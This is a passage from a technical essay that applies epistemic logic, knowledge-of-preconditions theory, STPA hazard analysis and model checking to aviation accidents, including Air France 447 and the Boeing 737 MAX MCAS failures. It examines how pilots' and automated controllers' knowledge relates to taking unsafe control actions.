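where accepts(a) means that the agent knowingly accepts the danger of a. An unsafe action then shows that the agent either believes it to be safe or has accepted the risk, and the earlier conclusions follow only once the observer has ruled out acceptance. For an airline crew in level cruise, that is easy, since hardly any pilot would knowingly risk a stall for no reason. Near a mountain it is much harder, and a computer that treats every unsafe input as a sign of ignorance may then interrupt a pilot who understands the danger and has chosen the least bad option.

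## Air France 447 and other accidents as test cases

Ahrenbach's main test of DASL is the loss of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. All 228 people on board died. The flight recorders captured both the crew's words and their control inputs, so one can compare the beliefs that DASL attributes to the pilot with what he said at the time.

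### From the iced probes to the stall

The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority. The aircraft was cruising at night at about 35,000 feet, close to the highest altitude it could hold. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest. Two copilots remained, and the one in the right seat was flying.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed displayed on the left fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the speed on the standby instrument fell a few moments later. The flight control computers switched from Normal to Alternate Law. The pilot flying took the controls, countered a roll to the right with large sideways inputs, and pulled the nose up, at one point raising it to 11 degrees in ten seconds.

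At that height a steep climb uses up speed quickly. The other copilot called out that they had lost the speeds, read out the change to alternate law, noticed the climb and asked the flying pilot several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began, and it sounded for 54 seconds. The flying pilot set maximum thrust and continued pulling back on the stick. The aircraft rose to about 38,000 feet and then fell.

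When the captain came back, a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was dropping at 10,000 feet per minute. The stall warning then stopped because the speed measurements had become invalid, but the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

The BEA describes the accident as a chain of events that began with conflicting airspeed readings and control inputs that destabilized the flight path. The crew then failed to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for that fault, corrected the climb too late and too little, and never recognized the stall.

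### The criminal case

BEA investigations do not apportion blame, so the criminal courts had to decide whether Airbus and Air France were also at fault. A lower court acquitted both companies in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), it found some imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris court of appeal reversed that decision, convicting both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fining each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

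The court's summary of its findings, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four faults by Airbus:

- The ECAM, the screen that shows failure messages to the crew, had no general message explaining where the failure came from.
- Airbus had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It classified the failure of the probes as "major" when a classification of "dangerous" would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft.
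- It was slow to inform airlines about the danger.

Air France had trained its crews inadequately for this situation and had made too little use of their reports of probe icing in 2008 and 2009. The court held that each of the six faults had certainly, though indirectly, contributed to the crash, and it rejected the defence that the pilots' errors alone had caused it. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the court as finding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026). In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus objects that the judgment contradicts both the prosecutors' submissions and the acquittal.

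The first fault concerns information missing from the cockpit, which DASL is supposed to identify. But the court wanted a message about the source of the failure. The ECAM did display the loss of protections, as "PROT LOST", and the other copilot read out the change of law.

### The encoding in Coq

Ahrenbach's encoding has three agents (pilot, copilot and autopilot) and twelve inputs, such as a nose-up command and a hard nose-up command. Real instruments show continuous values, so the encoding divides each scale into steps. One reading might stand for a nose-up attitude of 0 to 10 degrees and the next for 11 to 20 degrees. Airspeed has one cruise value, three grades of slow and three of fast. Each reading can appear on the left, middle or right instrument, and the aircraft is in Normal, Alternate 1 or Alternate 2 mode.

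An action is a record containing the agent, the input, whether others observe the action, and two configurations, one for its precondition (pre) and one for its safety precondition (pre_s). Ahrenbach calls the configuration at the time of the accident Config_1. The table compares Config_1 with the safety precondition of the hard nose-up command and with the BEA's findings.

| | Config_1 | pre_s(hard nose-up) | BEA |
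|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Alternate 2 | Normal | Alternate |
| Left airspeed | very slow | cruise | fell from about 275 to 60 knots |
| Middle (standby) airspeed | very slow | cruise | fell a few moments later |
| Right airspeed | cruise | cruise | not on the recorder, but fell by 2:10:07 |

With *a* for the hard nose-up command and K for the pilot's knowledge, the theorem that Ahrenbach proved in Coq is

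Config_1 ⇒ (⟨a⟩⊤ ⇒ ¬K pre_s(a) ∧ ¬K¬K pre_s(a))

Ahrenbach intends ⟨a⟩⊤ to mean "the pilot pulls hard". On this reading, the theorem means that a pilot who pulls hard in Config_1 does not know that the pull is safe and does not know that he lacks this knowledge. The proof follows the general derivation of missing knowledge from an unsafe action, a derivation Ahrenbach also checked in Coq.

Coq guarantees that the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions. Ahrenbach supplied everything specific to the accident by choosing the configuration, the input and the safety precondition, and also assumed that pilots do only what they believe to be safe. In the proof, Config_1 serves only to make pre_s(a) false, and the flight mode is enough for that. The encoding contains no aerodynamics, so if Ahrenbach had attached the same pre_s to a gentle nose-down command, Coq would have proved the same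 theorem about a pilot trying to recover from the stall.

Each action record also has only one full configuration for pre and one for pre_s. Config_1 satisfies pre and contradicts pre_s, so no state can satisfy both, and the encoded command is never safe when it is possible. A safe pull in Normal Law would need a separate record. The theorem still holds, but the encoding cannot represent a fault that makes a safe command unsafe, as happens to *pull* in the four-state model.

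The recorder did not store the right-hand airspeed and the instruments disagreed, so Ahrenbach assumed that the right-hand reading stayed correct. The BEA infers that it dropped too, slightly before the left one. The theorem still holds with this correction, since the mode alone makes the pull unsafe. However, the right-hand display was the flying pilot's, so in Config_1 he sees a normal speed and has no obvious reason for concern, whereas in the BEA's reconstruction his display has failed.

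### Whether the pilot believed in the protection

According to Ahrenbach, the "only explanation" for the aggressive nose-up commands is that the pilot mistakenly believed the aircraft was in Normal Law, which protects against a stall. The BEA treats this belief as one of several possibilities.

The pilot may have first pulled back on the stick in reaction to the aircraft's movements, or to regain about 300 feet that the display showed as lost. The blocked probe had made both the altitude and speed readings wrong. The BEA attributes the excessive force of the pull to the shock of the autopilot disconnecting and to a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude.

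It describes his continued pulling as harder to explain and lists several possible reasons. His attention may have been on the roll, the speed or the failure messages. He had wanted to climb before the autopilot disconnected, and may have carried out that plan half-consciously. The aircraft was near the edge of the cloud layer, and he may have been drawn to the clear sky. He may have been overloaded, or the turbulence may have masked the effect of his inputs. None of these explanations requires any belief about stall protection.

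Once the continuous stall warning had started, he may have thought that the aircraft was flying too fast. He had reduced thrust just before the warning, and he later said "I have the impression we have speed" and tried to extend the speedbrakes. A pilot who fears overspeed has a reason to raise the nose whether or not the aircraft is protected against stalling. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to steer, may also have misled him, because the bars had disappeared and then returned showing a climb instruction. The BEA adds that he may not have taken in the change of law, and may have shared "the common belief that the aeroplane could not stall". Ahrenbach gives this explanation, but the BEA presents it as one of several.

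The pilot's own words are harder to reconcile with the encoding. About ten seconds after the disconnection he said "we haven't got a good display of speed", and he continued to make nose-up inputs afterwards. Yet PR and the encoded pre_s together imply that he believed all the readings agreed on a cruising speed. The BEA cautions that his remark does not prove he understood the failure, but it is strong evidence that he did not believe all three readings were normal. Either PR fails for these later inputs, or pre_s includes a condition that he did not think a safe pull required.

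A modeller could remove the airspeed condition and leave only "the aircraft is in Normal Law". The pilot may have believed that, but the evidence would be PR itself, since nothing he said on the recording settles whether he did. The conclusion that he did not know the pull was unsafe is much better supported. It fits a pilot who feared overspeed, one who was following the flight director and one who was too overloaded to notice what his hand was doing.

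### Copa 201 and Asiana 214

Ahrenbach applies the same steps to two more accidents. In 1992, faulty wiring made the captain's attitude indicator on Copa 201 show a left bank that did not exist. The captain rolled the aircraft 80 degrees to the right, and it dived into the jungle. Ahrenbach's safety precondition for the roll is that the backup indicator also shows a left bank, so by PR the captain believed it did.

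Here the inferred belief is plausible. In Ahrenbach's account, investigators think the captain meant to put the backup's reading on his own display, but the switch he used sent his faulty reading to the copilot instead. If he did this before the roll, he would have thought the unchanged reading on his display came from the backup. He would then have made the right check but been misled by it, because his training module was out of date. A reminder to consult the backup would not have helped, because he would have thought he was already looking at it.

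Asiana 214 approached San Francisco too high in July 2013. The captain selected a flight mode that unexpectedly made the aircraft climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the thrust. According to Ahrenbach, this turned off a protection in the autothrottle, the system that controls engine thrust. The captain then pitched the nose down, and the aircraft descended too fast and struck an embankment in front of the runway. Three passengers died.

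A fault removed the protection on Air France 447, while the captain's action removed it on Asiana 214. Ahrenbach formalizes only the moment when the nose goes down, by which time the protection is already off. A model meant to prevent such an accident would also have to include the earlier step and treat the loss of protection as an effect of pulling back the thrust.

### The false-belief reading

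Alves and colleagues think a simpler explanation fits these cases better. Their first example is Air India 855, whose captain rolled steeply to the left and crashed after his attitude indicator wrongly showed a right bank. The captain said his instrument had "toppled", and the other pilot said his had too, because it showed the steep left bank the captain had just commanded. Other instruments showed the true attitude, and the flight engineer tried to point them out to the captain.

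Alves and colleagues define a false belief as

FB(φ) = Bφ ∧ ¬φ

and prove in PVS that the captain had one about the bank. They explain Air France 447 in the same way: the flying pilot wrongly believed that stall protection was active. He may not have known that the aircraft was in alternate law, or he may have known it without realizing what that meant. In both cases, they argue, the trouble was the belief itself and not his failure to notice a gap in his knowledge.

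The false-belief reading needs fewer assumptions. In DASL it follows from PR and the fact that the action is unsafe, without the disputed principle EP2 (that whoever believes something also believes that they know it). The two readings are equivalent given all of DASL's axioms, but someone who doubts EP2 can still accept the false-belief reading.

Alves and colleagues overstate their case in arguing that their reading would still hold if negative introspection were restored as an axiom for knowledge. It would hold only without EP2, because negative introspection and EP2 together rule out false beliefs.

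The false-belief reading of Air France 447, like Ahrenbach's, attributes to the pilot a belief in stall protection. The BEA considers that belief possible but not established.

Two other accidents count more strongly against the original analysis. Birgenair 301 took off with a wasps' nest in a Pitot tube, and Aeroperu 603 took off with maintenance tape over its static ports, the openings used to measure outside air pressure. Ahrenbach and Goodloe had attributed both crashes to a lack of negative introspection. Alves and colleagues reply that both crews knew their instruments were faulty but could not fly safely without air data.

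If the safety precondition of a control input includes a safe airspeed, these crews knew that they did not know whether it held. They had the awareness that Ahrenbach wants a cockpit to guarantee, but it did not prevent the accidents. Unlike a driver who doubts the brakes and can leave the car parked, a crew in the air has to keep making inputs. The crews are unlikely to have believed that each input was safe. By EP2, they would then also have believed that they knew their airspeed was safe, even though they knew that the instruments for measuring it had failed. A simple false belief about the safety of an input remains possible, but Alves and colleagues do not rely on one here.

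### Directing attention, diagnosing sensors, challenging the input

Ahrenbach proposes a monitor that would dim less important information until the pilot corrects the unsafe input. The BEA's findings give some support to reducing clutter. In the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning, another alarm sounded for 34 seconds in total, while failure messages quickly replaced one another on the ECAM. Dimming the flight director might have helped most, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed already includes switching it off. But directing attention works only if the cockpit displays the right information, and no message on Air France 447 identified the airspeed problem.

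Alves and colleagues propose that the aircraft diagnose its own sensors. They think automatic diagnosis would have found the bad air data on Birgenair 301 and Aeroperu 603 early enough to abandon the take-off, and that Air India 855 had enough correct attitude data to mask the captain's faulty indicator. An advantage of this remedy is that it does not depend on a theory of what the pilot believes.

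Air France 447 shows that diagnosing a fault is not enough if the diagnosis does not reach the crew. The BEA found that the flight control computers had a monitor designed to detect blocked probes and that it worked, since it triggered the change to alternate law. The crew learned only the consequences, such as the lost autopilot and the new law. They were not told the cause, and the appeal court faulted Airbus for that omission.

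The aircraft could also challenge the pilot's input, as Alves and colleagues suggest. In effect, the stall warning did this for 54 seconds. The BEA found that almost all the crews who had heard it in earlier incidents considered it surprising and irrelevant, because in alternate law even moderate turbulence can set it off briefly. Later in the flight, the warning was silent while the pilot held the nose up and sounded when he lowered it, so it seemed to warn against the correct input. A challenge that crews have learned to distrust, or that stops when its sensors fail, may be worse than none. The other copilot's requests to descend had more effect, but he gave no target attitude or altitude and soon went back to diagnosing the fault.

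The best-supported remedy for Air France 447 is a clear message that the airspeeds are unreliable, together with the procedure to follow. This message and procedure would have been useful whether the pilot flying trusted the stall protection, feared overspeed or had no clear belief.

### What six chosen accidents can show

Ahrenbach and Goodloe's earlier article analysed Air India 855, Birgenair 301, Aeroperu 603 and Air France 447, and the DASL paper added Copa 201 and Asiana 214. In every case the modellers already knew that the aircraft had crashed and which input had contributed, so they could choose a safety precondition that the input violated. Because the proof works for any action whose pre_s is false, it was then bound to succeed, and the six successes do not count as six confirmations of the theory.

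Evidence about the pilots' beliefs can test the theory if it is independent of PR. On Air France 447, the flying pilot's remark about the speed display conflicts with the belief that the encoding assigns to him. The crews of Birgenair 301 and Aeroperu 603 seem to have had the awareness that the theory implies they lacked. One such case is enough to refute a principle meant to hold for every pilot, so a few selected accidents are more useful for refuting DASL's assumptions than for confirming them.

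The selection also leaves out flights that ended well. The BEA studied earlier cases in which aircraft lost their airspeed readings in cruise. It found that crews never applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed and tended to dismiss the stall warning, but concluded that such brief warnings do not endanger a flight as long as its speed, attitude and thrust stay the same. Those crews misjudged the warning much as the crew of Air France 447 did at first, so the crash was due to the sustained climb and not to the misjudgement alone.

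To find out how often missing knowledge leads to an unsafe input, researchers would have to set the safety preconditions in advance and apply them to ordinary flights as well as accidents. In a simulator, they could also ask the pilots afterwards what they had believed. But simulator crews usually know roughly which failure to expect, so, as the BEA notes, they do not experience the startle that probably made the first pull on Air France 447 so violent.

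## Knowing that the safety precondition holds

Ahrenbach's axiom PR requires only that agents believe their actions to be safe. Beliefs can be false, so a system that must never act unsafely needs a stronger requirement. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions principle: if a condition must hold whenever an agent performs an action, the agent must also know that it holds whenever it performs the action. Unlike PR, which is an assumption about people, this principle is a theorem about any system that meets its specification.

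### Runs, local states and conscious actions

Moses's definitions come from distributed computing, the study of systems whose parts each have only some of the information. A run is one complete history of a system, with a global state, which covers everything in the model, at each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on. R is the set of all runs the modeller counts as possible. The local state of agent *i* is the information *i* can use to choose an action, such as the contents of a controller's memory.

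Agent *i* knows φ at a given time in a given run, written K_i φ, if φ is true at every time in every run of R at which *i* has the same local state. Knowledge in this sense requires no thought. In one of Moses's examples, a lamp switch in the OFF position knows that the lamp is not lit. If R contains a run in which the bulb has burnt out, a switch in the ON position does not know that the lamp is lit. An agent's knowledge therefore depends on which failures the modeller has included.

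An action is conscious for *i* if *i*'s local state determines whether *i* performs it. The term does not imply awareness. The commands of an ordinary deterministic control program are conscious actions, but a movement caused by a short circuit is not one.

A condition ψ is necessary for an action a if ψ is true whenever *i* performs a in any run of R. The theorem is then:

If a is conscious for *i* and does_i(a) → ψ is true throughout R, then does_i(a) → K_i ψ is true throughout R.

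The proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose *i* performs a at some point in a run, and take any other point, in the same run or another, at which *i* has the same local state.
2. Since a is conscious, *i* performs a there too.
3. Since ψ is necessary for a, ψ is true there.

So ψ is true at every point that *i* cannot tell apart from the actual one, and this is the definition of K_i ψ.

Moses illustrates the principle with a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine cannot reach the bank, so it does not pay her. If her account were empty and the connection were also down, the machine would have the same card, the same request and no reply from the bank. If it paid her in the first case, it would therefore also pay her in the second and break its rule. Although the rule is only about her balance, the machine must know that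 she has enough money before it pays her.

For safety, ψ is pre_s(a). If a controller must never perform a unless pre_s(a) holds, it must perform a only when it knows pre_s(a). This is also enough to meet the requirement, because whatever an agent knows is true.

Since this kind of knowledge depends only on the local state, it obeys axiom 5, which Ahrenbach rejects for pilots. A controller that does not know pre_s(a) always knows that it does not, so it has Safety Negative Introspection automatically. That alone does not make it safe, because someone still has to program it to work out from its data whether it knows pre_s(a), and to not perform a if it doesn't. Moses accordingly gives designers the tasks of getting the necessary information to the agent and making sure the agent detects that it has it.

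### When two states look the same

Suppose a controller has the same data d in two states, u and v, and pre_s(a) is true at u but false at v. A check on the controller's own data is a function c that returns "allow" or "block" for each possible value of the data. Then

c(data at u) = c(d) = c(data at v)

so the check returns the same answer in both states. If the answer is "allow", the controller can act unsafely at v. If it is "block", the controller misses a safe action at u. Adding more rules to the check, or replacing it with a trained neural network, only exchanges one function of d for another.

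Making the check random does not help either. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the argument for agents whose choices are partly random, such as language models. If everything the agent may look up returns the same results with the same probabilities in two worlds, the agent is equally likely in both to act before asking its first question. If the worlds differ slightly, the chances of acting this way can differ by at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two worlds give any set of observations. With a distance of 0.1, a check that allows 95% of safe actions must also allow at least 85% of unsafe ones.

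Zhao and colleagues tested this on requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight, using a search tool that returned one reservation even when two matched. Adding an instruction to do only what the user's words authorized made most agents more hesitant, and they acted over 20 percentage points less often when there was a single match. The instruction did not make them better at telling the two cases apart, since no agent's rate of acting differed by more than 9 points between one match and two.

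A designer who faces such a pair of states can add information that distinguishes them, for example by using another sensor or asking a person. Otherwise, the designer must either block the action in both states and lose the safe uses, or allow it in both and accept some risk.

### Faulty sources and silent alarms

An extra source of information may itself be faulty. In the extreme case, all of an agent's recorded inputs could be fake, like those of a brain in a vat. *The Persistence of False Memory* (2020) proves that such an agent cannot know that any event really took place, even if it has a perfect clock. By Moses's principle, it could never safely react to anything.

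Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, describes a solution, which is to require only K_i(correct_i → φ). The agent must know that φ holds if the agent itself is working correctly. This guarantees φ whenever a correct agent acts, and a faulty agent may not follow its program anyway.

When a system relies on information from others, its designers usually assume that at most f of the sources are faulty. If f + 1 sources report the same thing, at least one of them is correct, so the report is true. For example, if a controller has two sensors, of which at most one is faulty, and they agree, it knows that their reading is correct. If they disagree, it knows that one is wrong but not which. With a third sensor it could tell, because at least two of the three would be working and would agree.

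The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than a report. Nataf, Goren and Moses (2022), in *Null Messages, Information and Coordination*, study how a process can convey information by sending nothing. Suppose a working monitor stays silent only if φ is true. A controller that hears nothing then knows only that φ is true or the monitor has failed. The stall warning on Air France 447, for example, fell silent while the aircraft was still stalled. If at most f monitors can fail, silence from f + 1 monitors is enough for the controller to know that φ is true.

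### MCAS and its single sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is high, so the pilot has to pull harder to raise the nose further. In the University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019), John McDermid describes MCAS as in effect autonomous because it made decisions about stall without involving the pilots.

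Let *trim* be the nose-down command. MCAS operates only in manual flight with the flaps up, so these conditions belong to pre(trim). For the original system, pre_s(trim) must also require that the angle of attack really is high.

The original software took the angle from a single sensor. A high reading could come from an aircraft near a stall with a working sensor (state u), or from an aircraft in normal flight with a sensor that wrongly read high (state v). MCAS had the same data in both states, so it had to act in both or in neither, and it acted. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, found in its review of the aircraft that false data from one sensor had set off MCAS in both accidents. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repairer had miscalibrated the sensor and nobody had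 noticed.

MCAS could repeat a wrong command. If the pilot corrected the stabilizer with the electric trim switch and then released the switch, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer further, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the crew could no longer counter the effect with the control column alone.

Bergstra and Burgess (2019), in *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair*, point out that MCAS acted on one sensor even when the aircraft's second sensor gave a very different value. The information that could have distinguished u from v was thus part of the global state but not of MCAS's local state.

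Moses's principle would not have exposed the flaw to a modeller who left sensor failures out of R. In that model, the angle is high whenever the reading is high, so whenever MCAS acts, it knows that the angle is high.

### What the redesign changed

The FAA approved new software in November 2020. It compares the two sensors' readings and, if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. The threshold allows for the sensors' tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage.

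If the readings are close enough, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous result. The FAA describes this step as protection against a faulty signal that oscillates. It also ensures that the true angle is high when MCAS starts, provided that at most one sensor is wrong and the angle that activates MCAS stays the same. The previous result was below that threshold, so the median can rise above it only if both current readings are above it.

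| Change | Role |
|---|---|
| MCAS switches off if the sensors differ by more than 5.5° | Supplies knowledge that a sensor is wrong |
| MCAS uses the middle value | Supplies knowledge that the angle is high, if at most one sensor is wrong |
| MCAS activates only once until the measured angle has fallen again | Limits harm |
| MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down by at most 2.5° in each high-angle event | Limits harm |
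| MCAS switches off if the stabilizer gets too far from its position at the first activation | Limits harm by keeping the control column effective |
| Each flight control computer checks the other's trim commands | Limits harm from computer faults, whose commands are not conscious actions |

The new design also prevents some safe uses of MCAS. When the two sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which is wrong, so MCAS stays off even if the angle later becomes high. Several commenters, including the British Airline Pilots Association, wanted a third source so that MCAS could continue. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) rejects this because the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, and a pilot at a high angle can still lower the nose by pushing the column forward. A function that the aircraft needed to fly and land safely would have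 to keep working after a single failure.

The comparison would still miss a fault if both sensors failed in the same way at the same time. If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, it discards that sensor's data and MCAS uses only the other. MCAS then cannot distinguish state u from state v, as in the original design. The FAA considers a further, undetected failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

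The limits on harm change the action itself, which more information cannot do. In the FAA's tests, pilots could control the aircraft with the column alone after a single activation under the new limits. If the harm to avoid is loss of control, pre_s(trim) for one limited command is therefore true at v as well as at u. MCAS no longer needs to know the real angle to avoid that harm, although an unnecessary command is still undesirable.

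### Sensors that give probabilities

An "extremely improbable" failure can still happen. If R contains even one run in which both sensors wrongly give the same high readings that a truly high angle would produce, MCAS does not strictly know that the angle is high when it receives those readings. Taken literally, Moses's principle would then forbid any command whose safety depends on the angle. Designers therefore need a probabilistic version of the principle.

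*Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) replaces knowledge with a degree of belief, the probability that φ is true given the agent's local state. It depends on how common the dangerous and safe states are and how reliable the sensor is. According to the FAA, the 737 MAX should never reach the angles at which MCAS activates in normal flight, so real activations should be rare.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that in a million flights the angle really becomes high on 10, and any given sensor wrongly reads high on 20. Suppose also that a working sensor always registers a high angle. A single sensor then gives a false high reading on only 0.002% of flights, but

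P(angle is high | one sensor reads high) = 10 / (10 + 20) ≈ 33%

Two out of three activations would be wrong. If the two sensors fail independently, both wrongly read high on 20 × 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.0004 flights per million, and

P(angle is high | both sensors read high) = 10 / (10 + 0.0004) ≈ 99.996%

This depends heavily on the sensors' errors being independent. If one in twenty false readings comes from a cause that affects both sensors, such as a shared calibration error, both will wrongly read high on about one flight per million, and the probability falls to 10/11, or about 91%.

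Zamir and Moses prove that the probability that φ holds when an agent acts equals the agent's average degree of belief in φ when it acts. The result covers any action that the agent's local state determines, provided that one counts each performance of the action separately. An agent can therefore meet a strict target for the overall probability of φ while sometimes acting on very weak evidence.

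In their example, Alice wants to fire at the same moment as Bob. She sends him two messages, each with a 10% chance of getting lost. Bob fires if at least one arrives, and he sends back a "yes" or "no" that also has a 10% chance of getting lost. Alice fires regardless of what she hears. When she fires, Bob does too 99% of the time, but she occasionally fires after a "no", when she is certain that he won't fire. If she didn't fire after a "no", the 99% would rise to 99.9%.

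MCAS after a detected sensor fault is a similar case. With the figures above, a high reading from the one remaining sensor would be correct only a third of the time. If such faults occur on 100 flights per million, they add 0.002 wrong activations per million flights, so with independent sensors about 99.98% of all activations would still be correct, even though most activations after a detected fault would be wrong. A designer who set a minimum degree of belief for every activation would switch MCAS off after a detected fault too.

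A high overall target does limit how often this can happen. Zamir and Moses show that if φ holds at least 99.99% of the time when an agent acts, the agent must be at least 99% sure of φ on at least 99% of those occasions. They call this "probably approximately knowing".

How sure an agent should be before it acts depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong nose-down command is 1,000 times as bad as a missed one, MCAS should act only when the probability of a high angle exceeds 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Two sensors meet that standard if they are independent, but not if they have the shared cause of failure. If limits on the command make a wrong one only five times as bad as a missed one, the required probability drops to 5/6, or about 83%, and even the sensors with the shared cause meet it.

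Bergstra and Burgess allow that relying on one sensor might have been defensible on probabilistic grounds if the risk from unnecessary trim was negligible. With the figures used here, a wrong command would have to be less than half as bad as a missed one. The original MCAS fell far short of that condition because it could repeat its command until the crew lost control.

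## Finding unsafe but executable actions before operation

Boeing redesigned MCAS only after two aircraft had crashed. To find an unsafe action earlier, designers can search a model for a reachable state in which an agent performs a, pre(a) holds and pre_s(a) fails. A state is reachable if some sequence of actions and outside events leads to it from the start. With G for "at every step of every run", the designers hope to establish

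G ¬(does(a) ∧ ¬pre_s(a))

Any run that violates this formula shows how the unsafe action comes about. The formula can omit pre(a) because only executable actions can be performed.

Omitting does(a) would make the search almost useless. In the airliner model, one fault leads from w1 to w2, where a pull is executable and unsafe, so the search would succeed after one step. Most machines have states like this. For example, a driver on a two-lane road can steer into oncoming traffic at nearly any moment. Designers need to know which of these actions somebody will actually perform, so they have to model the people and programs that choose the actions as well as the machine.

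### Hazard analysis by hand

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the accidents to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them. It rests on Nancy Leveson's view that accidents in complex systems can arise from interactions between parts that all work as designed, which an analysis of component failures may overlook. The analyst lists accidents and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Each command in the diagram can be unsafe in four ways:

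- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- The controller gives a command that leads to a hazard.
- The controller gives a safe command too early, too late or out of order.
- The controller stops a safe command too soon or continues it too long.

A command that leads to a hazard is an unsafe but executable action. A missing command also counts as one if the model treats waiting as an action with its own safety precondition, as the airliner model does with *hold*. To cover errors of timing and duration, pre_s has to depend on a clock or on what has happened so far.

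John Thomas made these entries more formal. In his version, as Alves and colleagues describe it, an unsafe control action has four parts: the controller, the type of error, the command and the context in which the command leads to a hazard. For the airliner, these are the pilot, "given", *pull* and "protection is off". An analyst who found every context in which giving a command is hazardous would know the command's safety precondition.

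Thomas looks for these contexts systematically using context tables, which have a row for each combination of conditions. The table below covers the command to lower an aircraft's landing gear, with two conditions chosen for illustration.

| Landing imminent | Speed within the gear's limit | Hazard if commanded | Hazard if not commanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None | Landing without gear |
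| Yes | No | Damage to the gear | Landing without gear |
| No | Yes | Reduced speed and altitude | None |
| No | No | Damage to the gear | None |

In the second row, both commanding the gear and withholding the command are unsafe. The crew has to break off the landing and go around, an option the analyst might have missed without the table. But each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows, so ten conditions give 1,024. The table also contains only conditions someone thought of, so an analyst who forgets about hydraulic failure will not find it by filling in the cells.

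Alves and colleagues applied STPA to the landing gear of an airliner with one human pilot and an automated copilot. When there are two human pilots, normally the one who is not flying lowers the gear after checking the state of the aircraft, the clearance to land and the other pilot's instructions. In the analysis, one hazard, gear still up before touchdown, can lead to two outcomes. The aircraft may crash or catch fire if the pilots do not know the gear is up, but if they notice, they can go around, which takes extra time and money.

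In the second stage of STPA, analysts look for reasons a controller might give or withhold a command. Suppose the automated copilot does not lower the gear before touchdown. It may have learned to lower the gear only under certain conditions, and a failed sensor may keep it from detecting that they hold. A deeper cause may be that the developers did not test the sensor's reliability or train the copilot to handle its failure. Alves and colleagues draw these causes as a tree, which they find easier to follow than STPA's usual tables.

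Alves and colleagues offer the example as a demonstration and do not claim it is exhaustive. STPA prescribes steps but does not explain in detail how to carry them out, so the result depends on the analyst's skill and knowledge of the system. For a real aircraft, the analyst may have to go through hundreds of components. The method also gives little guidance on two controllers that each form their own view of the situation. A pilot who suspects a faulty sensor may move the gear lever by hand, and the automated copilot should then question the pilot rather than simply send the opposite command. But if the pilot is incapacitated, the copilot may have to take over. Alves and colleagues recommend simulations to find such conflicts, and software to do most of the tracing.

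### A model checker applied to Air France 447

A model checker is a program that tests whether a property holds in every reachable state of a model. If the property fails, it prints a counterexample, the path to the violating state. As an alternative to Ahrenbach's logic, Alves and colleagues applied model checking to what they call a trivialized version of Air France 447. They used SAL (Symbolic Analysis Laboratory), a set of model checkers from SRI International.

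The model consists of an aircraft, a pilot and an observer, which all advance one step at a time. Guarded rules describe what the aircraft and the pilot can do, and either may follow any rule whose guard is true. The main rules are these.

| Part | Guard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The airspeed probes are clear | The probes block, and the autopilot and stall protection switch off |
| Aircraft | The probes are blocked | The instruments disagree |
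| Aircraft | The stick is back and protection is off | The aircraft stalls |
| Pilot | The autopilot is off | The pilot notices this, and may or may not stop believing that protection is on |
| Pilot | The pilot believes that the autopilot is off and protection is on, and the instruments disagree | The pilot pulls the stick back |

The aircraft and the pilot can also do nothing, so the pilot may take any number of steps to notice a change. The pilot's beliefs that protection is on and that it is off are separate variables, and the rules alone would allow the pilot to hold both. Alves and colleagues add the observer to enforce axiom D. The observer marks any run in which the pilot holds both beliefs or neither, and the search ignores marked runs. This is stricter than axiom D, which allows a pilot to have no opinion about protection.

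They then asked SAL whether the aircraft could stall in an unmarked run. It found a path with four steps:

1. The probes block, and the autopilot and protection switch off. The pilot does nothing.
2. The instruments begin to disagree. The pilot notices that the autopilot is off but still believes that protection is on.
3. The pilot pulls the stick back.
4. The aircraft stalls, and in the same step the pilot realizes that protection is off.

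The unsafe action is the pull in step 3. If the modellers had specified in SAL that pre_s(pull) requires protection, SAL could have reported the violation there, one step before the stall. The advantage of searching for the stall itself is that nobody has to work out pre_s first.

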